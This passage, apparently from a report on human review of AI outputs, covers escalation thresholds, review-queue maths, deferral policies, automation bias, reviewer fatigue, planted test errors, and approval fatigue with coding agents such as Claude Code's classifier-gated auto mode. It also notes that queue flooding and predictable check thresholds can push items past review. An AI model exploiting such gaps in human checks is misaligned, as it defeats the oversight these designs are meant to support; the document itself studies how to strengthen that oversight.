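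Any change to the AI system can make an old threshold unsafe, even if the model stays the same. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one set of instructions, then changed the instructions. More formal wording made almost no difference. When they asked the model to reason step by step, the error rate on accepted answers rose to 20 percent, twice the limit. They found this only by labelling new answers. A new threshold based on labelled answers produced under the new instructions cut the error rate to 7 percent, but the model then answered 36 percent of the questions instead of 67 percent.

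An organisation can catch some of these problems before release by testing each new version of the system on a set of labelled inputs from every category. It has to refresh that set because both the questions and the rules change. Chen and colleagues report that TikTok often updates its labelling rules monthly, and an update can make a previously correct label wrong. Until there are enough new labels, the safest choice for high-harm categories is to return to full review, if there are enough reviewers.

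## Matching escalations to the reviewers available

A fixed threshold sends a certain share of outputs to review, regardless of how many outputs arrive or how many reviewers are working. Suppose the pharmacy's threshold escalates 5 percent of answers. At 960 answers an hour, pharmacists receive 48 items, and a team that can clear 60 an hour keeps up easily. On a busy winter weekend with 1,320 answers an hour, they receive 66 and fall further behind every hour. A fixed list of categories has the same weakness, since parents ask more questions about children's doses when a virus is going round. On a quiet night, a fixed rule leaves pharmacists idle while the assistant releases answers they could have checked.

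### How waiting time grows

Review delays grow well before the team reaches its limit. The table shows the average time between escalation and decision for a team that clears 60 items an hour.

| Items escalated per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 80 percent | 5 minutes |
| 57 | 95 percent | 20 minutes |
| 59.4 | 99 percent | 100 minutes |

The average time to clear an item, in hours, is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). With capacity for 60 items an hour, each item takes 5 minutes when 48 arrive an hour and 20 minutes when 57 do, so 19 percent more work quadruples the time. If a tenth of the team is off sick, capacity falls to 54. Items then take 10 minutes each at 48 an hour, and at 57 an hour the backlog grows without limit.

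These figures assume that items arrive at random and wait in one queue, first come, first served. They also assume that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long) and that the team works like a single reviewer who averages one minute per item. With ten reviewers who each average ten minutes per item, the times would be about 12, 27 and 106 minutes. All of these are long-run averages, so a busy shift that starts with an empty queue may end before waits get that long.

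If the pharmacy replaced its shared queue with a separate queue for each half of the team, the average time at 57 items an hour would double to 40 minutes, because one half would sometimes be idle while the other had a backlog.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, which allows for any spread of review times:

average wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × average review time

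Here u is the share of capacity in use, and v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. The table assumes v = 1, which at 57 items an hour gives a wait of 19 minutes, plus one minute for the review. If every review took exactly a minute, v would be zero and the wait would be 9.5 minutes. Bursts of arrivals, such as those after a website fault, also lengthen the wait. The 1 in the formula is for random arrivals, and bursty arrivals need a higher number. If that number is 3, the wait at 57 items an hour doubles to about 38 minutes.

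Because of the variance term, a tool that saves time on average can still make tasks wait longer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, people complete a task unaided in about an hour, with little variation. With an AI draft, the average falls to 51 minutes, but some errors get past the reviewer and take a long time to repair later. If a new task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without the AI and 42 minutes with it. The AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because saving time on each task reduces the wait more when a team is near capacity.

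A review team should therefore count returning items in its workload. If one in ten pharmacy reviews leads to a complaint and another review, 48 new items an hour require about 53 reviews, and an item's average total time with the team doubles from 5 to 10 minutes.

### An admission rule that responds to the queue

The obvious remedy is to escalate less when the queue is long. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, worked out how much less, and for which items. They model a social network where at most one post arrives in each short period. The system's only information about a post is its type, such as the features a neural network extracts from it. Each type has a distribution of harm, and only human review can establish the harm of a particular post. Harm is measured per period that a post stays up, and it is negative for a beneficial post. People view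 each post for a limited time.

When a post arrives, the system immediately keeps or removes it, then decides whether to add it to the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the system chooses which waiting post comes next. The reviewer discovers the post's true value and reverses the first decision if it was wrong. If nobody reviews a post, the first decision is final.

If the system keeps every post of a type, it suffers the harm of the bad ones. If it removes them all, it loses the benefit of the good ones. It picks whichever costs less, so the loss from not reviewing a post is:

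loss per period = the smaller of (expected harm from keeping it) and (expected harm from removing it)

Multiplying this by the post's lifetime gives the equivalent of the probability of an error times its harm in the earlier rule for valuing a review. Two invented types show why the average is a poor guide to it.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Value per period | +0.1 or −0.1, with equal odds | +10 with probability 0.1, otherwise −2 |
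| Average value | 0 | −0.8 |
| Expected harm from keeping | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Expected harm from removing | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Loss without review | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Reviewing a type B post is worth twenty times as much as reviewing a type A post. Type B looks safe on average but contains an occasional very harmful post, while a wrong decision about a type A post hardly matters. A policy that reviews borderline averages would still choose type A, because its average is exactly on the borderline between keeping and removing. Lykouris and Weng argue that existing practice, including Meta's, largely amounts to such a policy: it sets two fixed thresholds on the average and sends posts between them to people. This works if all types have a similar spread of harm.

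The benefit of a review has to be set against the delay it causes to other posts. Lykouris and Weng's policy, which they call BACID, estimates this delay from the number of posts of the same type already waiting. It admits a new post if:

β × loss per period × lifetime ≥ number of that type waiting

The constant β converts harm into places in the queue. It is set to 1 divided by the square root of (number of types × longest lifetime). With two types that both have a lifetime of 800 periods, β is 1/40. The left-hand side is then 0.05 × 800 / 40 = 1 for type A and 1.0 × 800 / 40 = 20 for type B. The policy admits a type A post only if at most one other is waiting, and a type B post if at most 20 are.

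Reviewers next take the oldest post from the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed. If both types take equally long to review, and 15 type B posts are waiting but only one or two type A posts, reviewers work on type B. While those type A posts wait, the policy admits no more of their type. When more reviewers arrive, the type B queue shrinks, reviewers get to type A again, and the policy admits more of both types without anyone resetting a threshold.

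Lykouris and Weng judge a policy by its regret, which is its average loss per period beyond that of an idealised benchmark. The benchmark knows all arrival rates and staffing levels in advance, and its reviews involve no delay. Regret can grow in direct proportion to the lifetime of posts if a policy sends either no posts or all posts to human review. In their example, one post arrives in every period and the team completes a review every two periods on average, so the backlog keeps growing if the policy sends everything. If posts have a lifetime of 1,000 periods, a post that arrives after roughly the first 1,000 periods is reviewed only after people have stopped viewing it, so sending everything to review can end up protecting almost nobody.

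For a given number of types, regret under BACID grows no faster than the square root of the longest lifetime. If lifetimes become 100 times longer, this limit rises about tenfold, while the regret of the two extreme policies can rise a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also constructed a case in which no deterministic policy can do better than square-root growth.

They then ran a simulation in which staffing dropped from nine reviewers to two for a fifth of the time. One competing policy adjusted its admissions to the expected arrivals and staffing in each period but ignored the actual queue. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes between 50 and 500 periods, while the regret of policies that ignored the queue generally rose in proportion to the lifetime. An organisation that plans a different threshold for each hour of the week should still adjust those thresholds when the queue differs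 from the plan.

The model assumes that reviewers are perfect and lifetimes are known. An organisation could allow for imperfect reviewers by multiplying the loss by their catch rate. Obtaining the full distribution of harm in each type is harder, but it is necessary because all the value of reviewing type B comes from one post in ten.

With thousands of types, a separate count for each would be too low to reflect the real delay. Lykouris and Weng therefore group types that take about the same time to review and count everything waiting in each group. A company with 30 categories could do the same, keeping 30 estimates of harm but only three or four queues.

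### Reviewing some items for their labels

A new system has to use its own reviews to estimate how harmful each type is. One common approach, called optimism, is to use the highest plausible loss for each type. Poorly understood types then look worth reviewing, and their estimates improve as reviews accumulate.

Lykouris and Weng show that an optimistic policy can fail completely. In their example, half of all text posts and 95 percent of videos are harmful. Text posts last 96 times as long as videos, so more of them can wait in the queue, and many are already waiting when the first video arrives. Reviewers always choose from the longer queue, so they almost certainly never review a video. Without labels, the system's estimate of the average harm of a video stays at zero, so it keeps every video. In a similar simulation lasting 100,000 periods, the optimistic policy never reviewed a post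 of the second type.

Their remedy is a second queue that holds one post. If this queue is empty and the system can't yet tell whether a type of post is harmful or beneficial on average, a new post of that type enters it and is reviewed ahead of all the others. The resulting label helps settle the default decision for every later post of that type, so it can be worth far more than correcting one post. This learning adds to the regret, but the addition shrinks towards zero the longer the system runs.

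Some organisations set aside a fixed share of staff for labelling instead. Lykouris and Weng object that this can waste reviewers' time because it doesn't adapt to changing arrivals. Their method stops collecting these extra labels once a type's average harm is clear, which makes sense only because they assume that this average never changes. Where it does change, an organisation still needs the random audits described in the previous section.

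### Choosing a reviewer for each case

Reviewers' skills matter as well as their number. Suppose one pharmacist is right on 95 percent of refund cases and 90 percent of interaction cases, a colleague is right on 90 and 60 percent respectively, and each has time for one more case. If the refund comes up first and goes to the better reviewer, the colleague gets the interaction, and the expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the cases gives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

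Alves and colleagues built this kind of assignment into their fraud-detection system in 2024. One model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each alert. Training it requires only one analyst's decision per past case, whereas earlier methods needed every analyst to judge every case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, keeping each analyst within their limit for that batch. The organisation can change the limits daily to account for holidays and sick leave, without retraining anything.

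They compared this with giving each alert to the analyst who seemed best for it, or to the next best if that analyst was full. Their method did better in five of six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. In one typical scenario, counting a missed fraud as 1, weighted errors came to 3.40 per 100 alerts under their method, 3.63 under the simpler one and 4.0 under random assignment. The two methods also estimated the analysts' skills differently, so batch assignment may not explain the whole gain. The nine simulated analysts and the classifier each had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts, so the test didn't examine how many to escalate.

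Assigning cases by skill can give the best analyst all the hardest ones, which makes that person's error rate look worse. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. These allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's performance has changed.

### Reviewers whose accuracy changes during a shift

Alves and colleagues assume that an analyst is as good at the end of the day as at the beginning. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. In their model, a reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls as the reviewer completes more reviews. On one of their example curves, accuracy in a session of 100 items would start at 90 percent, climb to nearly 100 percent after five reviews, then drop to 85 percent after about 38 and 71 percent after 70.

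In such a model, every escalation leaves the reviewer slightly more tired for the next one. The FALCON system therefore bases each decision on the current item and how many reviews the reviewer has already done. It learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximise accuracy over the whole session while keeping the share of items sent to the reviewer within set limits. It may send a hard item to a fresh reviewer but leave a similar one to the AI later in the session.

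Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday photographs, colon tissue, bone microscopy and photographs labelled by emotion. It was generally more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of coverage, including in tests with fatigue patterns it had not been trained on. However, all the reviewers were simulated, and some became much less accurate as they worked. On the everyday photographs, their accuracy fell towards 40 to 50 percent within a session of at most 200 reviews, with no breaks. Their errors also depended only on workload, so a tired reviewer was as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one. The results support taking workload into account if accuracy really does fall this way, but a company would have to measure its own reviewers before setting a limit on reviews per shift.

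Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, do not assume any particular curve. Their system learns to predict the reviewer's accuracy from whether recent decisions were right, so it can also track someone whose accuracy recovers after lunch. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than a standard system that ignores time. These reviewers were simulated too, although the accuracy curves in the photograph test came from real annotators.

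As evidence that real accuracy drifts, Mou and colleagues cite an exercise in which 197 radiologists read mammograms with a specificity of 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. They also found nine image annotators who had passed attention checks but lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the two halves of a session. They selected these nine because their accuracy fell, so the nine cases don't show how common such declines are.

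A practical difficulty is that the system needs prompt feedback on whether the reviewer was right. In content moderation, the reviewer's decision is often final, so someone else would have to recheck a sample. The system also gets no new data on a reviewer while it sends them no cases. It might stop sending cases after a run of mistakes and then miss an improvement in the reviewer's accuracy, so it would make sense to keep sending one occasionally.

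### When a long queue leads to skipped checks

Even an alert reviewer may check less when many items are waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and decides how long to spend on it. Time spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so the reviewer skips any draft whose risk is below this threshold:

risk threshold = cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

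As the review queue gets more congested, reviewer time becomes more valuable, so the threshold for checking a draft rises. In their numerical example, the same number of drafts arrive per hour, but more of them are risky. Checking them takes longer, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from 10.6 to 32.9 percent. A draft with a 20 percent chance of error would be checked before this change but not after it.

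Reviewers also spend less time on the drafts they check. In the same example, the formula for review time gives a draft with a 50 percent chance of error 46 minutes at first and 13 minutes under the heavier load. Reviewers stop once the remaining risk falls to the threshold, so the chance that a checked draft still contains an error rises from 10.6 to 32.9 percent.

Bartolucci and Vivo derived these results from a model and did not observe any reviewers. In the model, skipping checks is a sensible response to a shortage of time. The next section covers experiments on human attention, which deal with other reasons why reviewers miss errors. For a routing policy, the danger is that the records show a review for every medication answer when some of those answers got only a glance. A manager can look for this by comparing the time per review on busy and quiet days. If reviews get much shorter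 as the queue grows, it would be better to escalate fewer low-harm items so that reviewers can check the rest properly. Otherwise each reviewer decides alone which items to check properly, and nobody records those decisions.

### Reserving time for high-harm categories

The simplest way to protect an important category is to put it first in the shared queue. Suppose 12 of the pharmacy's 57 escalated items an hour are about children's doses, and pharmacists always take these next without interrupting a review in progress. Under the assumptions of the first table, the average time to a decision falls from 20 minutes to about 2 for dose answers and rises from 20 to about 25 for everything else. If arrivals rise to 66 an hour, the average for dose answers is still just over 2 minutes, but the rest of the queue grows by six items an hour.

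Reserving some staff for dose answers would work less well here. A dose team that could clear 20 items an hour would take 7.5 minutes per answer, and the remaining staff could clear only 40 of the 45 other items that arrive each hour. Separate staff make sense when a category needs a qualification that most reviewers lack, as clinical questions might.

Priority doesn't shorten the queue as a whole, so the pharmacy also needs to vary how many low-harm items it escalates. To keep the average time at 10 minutes, a team that clears 60 items an hour can accept 54. Twelve of those are dose answers, which leaves room for 42 others. If illness cuts capacity to 45 an hour, the team can accept 39, which leaves room for only 27 others. The pharmacy can rank these other items by the value of reviewing them and adjust the threshold every hour to fit. This is cruder than BACID but needs only a staff rota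 and recent arrival counts.

### Setting the order of service

For the other items, the order should depend on how much harm waiting does and how long a review takes. Suppose two answers have already gone out. One takes 2 minutes to review and does an expected 6 units of harm an hour until someone corrects it. The other takes 10 minutes and does 10 units an hour. Reviewing the 2-minute answer first leads to 2.2 units of harm in total, while the reverse order leads to about 2.9. The general rule is to divide harm per hour by review time and start with the highest result. If the answers are held until review instead, the harm is what the delay does to the customer.

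Under any such order, some low-ranking items may never be reviewed. Reviewing items strictly in order of arrival seems fairer, but it makes every item late when the team can't keep up, including the urgent ones. A better safeguard is to set a deadline for each category, after which the item leaves the queue and a default decision applies. Staff then don't spend time on items that no longer matter, such as a delivery estimate for a parcel that has already arrived.

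### Deciding what happens to items nobody reaches

The default can be to release the output or to block it. One way to choose is to compare the expected costs, as Lykouris and Weng do for keeping or removing a post. In the previous section's invented figures, releasing an unchecked answer about a child's dose has an expected cost of 18.8 reviews. Suppose that blocking a correct answer and asking the parent to phone a pharmacist costs as much as 5 reviews. About 96 percent of the answers are correct, so blocking has an expected cost of 0.96 × 5 = 4.8, and the pharmacy should block. For an escalated refund with a 20 percent chance of being wrong, suppose that a wrong refund costs 10 reviews and refusing a valid one costs 5. Releasing the refund has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and blocking it has an expected cost of 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the pharmacy should pay.

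Holding an item postpones this choice and is worthwhile only if a reviewer will get to the item soon. If each hour the parent waits counts as much as 2 reviews, holding the dose answer for more than about two and a half hours is worse than blocking it at once. When the expected wait is longer than that, the assistant should immediately tell the parent to phone. The table gives one possible set of rules.

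| Category | While the item waits | If nobody reaches it by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Children's doses | Hold the answer and show the pharmacist's phone number | Block it and ask the customer to phone |
| Interactions between medicines | Hold the answer and advise the customer to ask before combining the medicines | Block it and ask the customer to phone |
| Refunds | Hold for up to one working day | Pay, up to a set amount |
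| Delivery dates | Release at once | Drop it from the queue |

Some messages can't wait for a reviewer. If a customer may be describing an overdose, for example, the assistant should give emergency contact details straight away.

Automatic release also gives dishonest users a reason to flood the queue. Someone who wants a false refund could submit hundreds of requests and wait for the deadline to pass. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that a predictable checking rule invites attacks just below its threshold, and suggest making checks partly random. The pharmacy could also hold refunds by default, instead of paying them, whenever requests rise suddenly.

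Outputs released at the deadline should count as accepted without review. If the pharmacy escalates 10 percent of its answers but a fifth of those go out unchecked, its coverage is 92 percent instead of 90. Its random audits should also include these unchecked answers, which are likely to contain more errors than those it never escalated.

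## Keeping reviewers accurate

Even when items reach reviewers in time, halving the catch rate halves the harm averted, and the reviews cost just as much.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates human review of AI-flagged cases in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The simulation initially assumes that AI flags 80 percent of detectable payment errors and that staff correct 80 percent of the real errors it flags. If either rate alone falls to 60 percent, reviewing only the flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to the target. The result is the same because the share of detectable errors corrected is the product of the two rates, which is 48 percent in both cases. An organisation that tests how well its AI finds errors therefore has as much reason to test how well its reviewers correct them.

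### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two results: people follow wrong advice, and they miss problems the machine did not flag.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

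| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled images. These figures don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. The run of 10 correct suggestions may also have made them unusually trusting.

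A July 2026 study has a better baseline, since the same people read the same cases with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 readers first interpreted the images unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent. On healthy cases that it wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent, so the harm came from the missing marks. The study was a small pilot, with only 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark among its 60 cases, but the result is worrying for anyone who reviews AI answers, because an answer that leaves out a warning also gives the reviewer no sign that something is missing.

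Other experiments found much less bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 7 percent figure somewhat understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Under time pressure, the experts didn't give way to the AI more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

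*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with one from the general public on a task where people could check the AI's suggestion against a guide. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. The study measured only whether people followed wrong advice, so it couldn't detect the kind of failure that hurt the mammogram readers most.

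The setting seems to explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. But expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias, since the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues studied were experts doing a familiar task and still showed it.

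The most relevant evidence for a review queue comes from people checking text written by a language model. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed factual errors about as often as omissions. Such failures also happen outside experiments. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who cited non-existent cases nor the trial court whose order relied on them had caught the error.

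### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a simulated baggage-screening task in which they changed only how often a target appeared. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

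Professionals also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had mammography experts read the same cancers in two settings. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the experts missed 30 percent in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent in a set where it was common.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change consistently. By the same logic, a reviewer who hardly ever sees a wrong answer would need stronger grounds to call an answer wrong, and so would miss more errors but change fewer correct answers by mistake.

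Most low-prevalence conditions in these experiments had targets in 2 to 5 percent of trials, and all were compared with a rate of around 50 percent. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with large effects were over-represented. Participants in the experiments searched images, so applying the results to people who read AI answers is an extrapolation.

### The break-even catch rate

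This matters for routing because the error rate in the review queue depends on the policy. In the three-category example, the medication queue contains 40 errors in 500 outputs, or 8 percent. The low-score queue contains 100 errors, or 20 percent. Reviewers of the medication queue may therefore have a lower catch rate.

Reviewers of the medication queue would avert 2,000 units of harm if they caught every medication error. Reviewers of the low-score queue avert 568 units at a catch rate of 80 percent. Reviewing the medication queue therefore averts more harm if reviewers catch more than 568/2,000, or about 28 percent, of its medication errors. The earlier threshold of 11 percent was lower because it was based on reviewers being equally bad at catching medication errors in both queues. Here, reviewers of the low-score queue still catch 80 percent of every kind of error.

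The medication queue contains 2,000 units of harm and the low-score queue contains 710, so reviewers of the medication queue catch at least as much harm if their catch rate is at least 710/2,000, or 36 percent, of the low-score queue's. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages had catch rates close to 28 percent, but that doesn't rule out the medication queue, because reviewers who did that badly on one queue would be unlikely to catch 80 percent on the other. The next table repeats the calculation for less harmful medication errors.

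| Harm per medication error | Harm in the medication queue | Harm in the low-score queue | Break-even ratio of catch rates | Break-even catch rate if the low-score queue's is 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 710 | 36 percent | 28 percent |
| 20 | 800 | 410 | 51 percent | 41 percent |
| 10 | 400 | 310 | 78 percent | 62 percent |

In Wolfe and colleagues' most extreme comparison, the share of targets found fell from 93 to 70 percent, a drop of about a quarter. Going from 20 percent errors to 8 percent is a much smaller change and should have a smaller effect. The low-prevalence effect alone is therefore very unlikely to reverse the choice when a medication error counts for 20 or 50 units, but it might at 10 units. A combined rule is less vulnerable to this effect because 16 percent of the outputs in its queue are wrong.

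Reviewers with a high average catch rate can still miss rare, dangerous errors. In the medication queue, a misplaced decimal point might appear only once in several thousand answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of about 200 million trials from the phone game Airport Scanner. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags, but only 27 percent of the rarest ones. If the rarest errors are also the most harmful, software built to catch them, such as a maximum-dose check based on weight, would be safer than relying on a reviewer to spot them.

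### Attention over a long session

Researchers have studied loss of vigilance since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In a series of experiments, Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. These results led to rules that limit continuous work, including breaks every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners.

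The largest study of real work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no such decline. It covered 360 experts reading mammograms from 1.07 million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. By the 200th case, they recalled 3.24 percent of women for further tests, down from 4.66 percent at the start, and took 55 seconds per case, down from 74. Two experts had read many of the cases in opposite orders, and the pattern appeared in both, so an uneven mix of cases doesn't explain it.

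Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers gradually required more evidence before recalling a woman, as people do when targets are rare. In England, this reduced false alarms without reducing the number of cancers detected. But a similar Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a small drop in cancers detected, of about 5 percent over the first 100 cases. Readers in both countries could take breaks when they liked.

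Very long shifts may make reviewers less accurate. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists working more than 10 hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one rose from 1 percent to 2 percent in the last two hours.

For a review team, this evidence favours limiting total shift length and letting reviewers choose their own breaks. It gives little support for a compulsory stop every half hour. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a baggage-screening study in which screeners working 20-minute sessions found the same share of simulated threats as screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they chose. None of these studies tested rotation between different kinds of work, so an organisation that rotates staff should compare catch rates before and after the switch.

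### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Reviewers have some of the worst catch rates with coding agents, which write and run software for a user. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 percent of these prompts.

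Nearly all of the commands may have been safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the developer blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier behind auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agents work longer without interruption. A full comparison would also need to show how often people and the classifier block safe commands.

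The old default was in effect a category-only policy, and it failed because the category was far too broad. Users had to approve one command after another, most of them harmless, and the few dangerous ones looked much like the rest. The classifier works more like a per-item score, and it did much better here. A category rule for a coding agent would have to be narrower, perhaps covering only commands that delete data or publish code.

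Users behave differently when the agent asks them to approve a plan. They reject 39 percent of plans, according to Hyrax. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans. People may therefore review better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. But a sound plan can still go wrong while the agent carries it out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs alone will miss some of an agent's errors, and that people need to supervise it as it works.

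### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct way to reduce automation bias is to hide the AI's verdict until reviewers have reached their own. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which asking people to decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI. The pathology experts who gave way to the AI in only 7 percent of assessments had made their own estimates first, but that study had no comparison group that saw the AI's figure from the start.

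Suppose a pharmacist reads only the customer's question, writes down a dose, and is right 95 percent of the time. Software then compares that dose with the AI's. If the pharmacist and the AI don't tend to make the same mistakes, the pharmacist would disagree with at least 38 of the 40 wrong answers in the medication queue and about 23 of the 460 correct ones. A second look at those 61 answers could settle most of them.

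The method takes longer because the reviewer has to do the task instead of checking the AI's output. It works for a dose or a refund decision but not for a two-page letter. For longer texts, a reviewer could first list the points the answer must contain, which would also make omissions easier to see.

When the reviewer has to see the AI's answer, the screen should make that answer easy to check and correct. Explanations from the AI can make people rely on it more, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. Showing the relevant passage of the approved leaflet next to the dose would make checking easy in this way. Correcting an answer should also take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected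 fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by putting answers it knows to be wrong into the queue. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, in which they add a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tell the screener immediately afterwards that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

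If the pharmacy planted 10 wrong answers among each day's 500 reviews, it would have planted 50 after five days. If reviewers caught 40 of them, the measured catch rate would be 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 66 to 90 percent. The software has to remove every planted answer, including those that a reviewer approved, so that none reaches a customer.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the pharmacy should also recheck some approved answers. Suppose reviewers correct 32 medication errors and approve the other 468 answers. If the pharmacy carefully rechecks a quarter of the approved answers (117) and finds 2 errors, the reviewers probably missed about 8 in all, which again gives a catch rate of 80 percent. An estimate based on only two errors is very rough, so the pharmacy should combine several weeks of rechecks.

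Planting items can also help reviewers find more real targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar shapes. In some sessions, the researchers added items that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent without a significant rise in false alarms. The gain seemed to come from making targets appear more common, and it didn't extend to a type of target that was never planted. A pharmacy that plants only wrong doses therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing missing warnings.

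This improvement takes time away from reviewing real items. Becker and colleagues used 50 planted items for every 150 real ones. In the same time, the students could have searched 200 real items and, even at the lower success rate, found about a fifth more real targets. A few planted errors are therefore worthwhile as a measurement, but planting enough to change reviewers' expectations makes sense only when the team has time to spare. An older experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

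Feedback on ordinary items could be counterproductive. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right strengthened the low-prevalence effect, presumably because it kept reminding them that targets were rare. Giving feedback only on planted errors avoids this problem.

### Specialist queues and second readers

Under category routing, reviewers know what kind of mistake to look for, which partly offsets the lower error rate among the items they review. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person searched for one type than when everyone searched for all types. In *How did I miss that?*, people missed 9 percent of targets that they knew exactly and 23 percent of those defined only as a broad class, even though both were equally common. A pharmacist reviewing only dose answers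 can check the age, weight, unit and interval every time, while someone reviewing low-scoring answers on every subject is told only to find whatever is wrong.

A second reader can catch errors the first one missed. If each catches 60 percent of errors independently, together they catch 84 percent. But double reading takes twice the time, and when every item in a queue is equally risky, reviewers catch more errors by spending that time on unread items. In the medication queue, one reader per answer would catch 24 of the 40 errors, while two readers on half of the answers would catch about 17. Double reading therefore suits cases where an error would do the most harm, or teams that have already read their whole queue.

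The readers' mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of targets tend to develop the same bias, so extra opinions don't simply cancel it out. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

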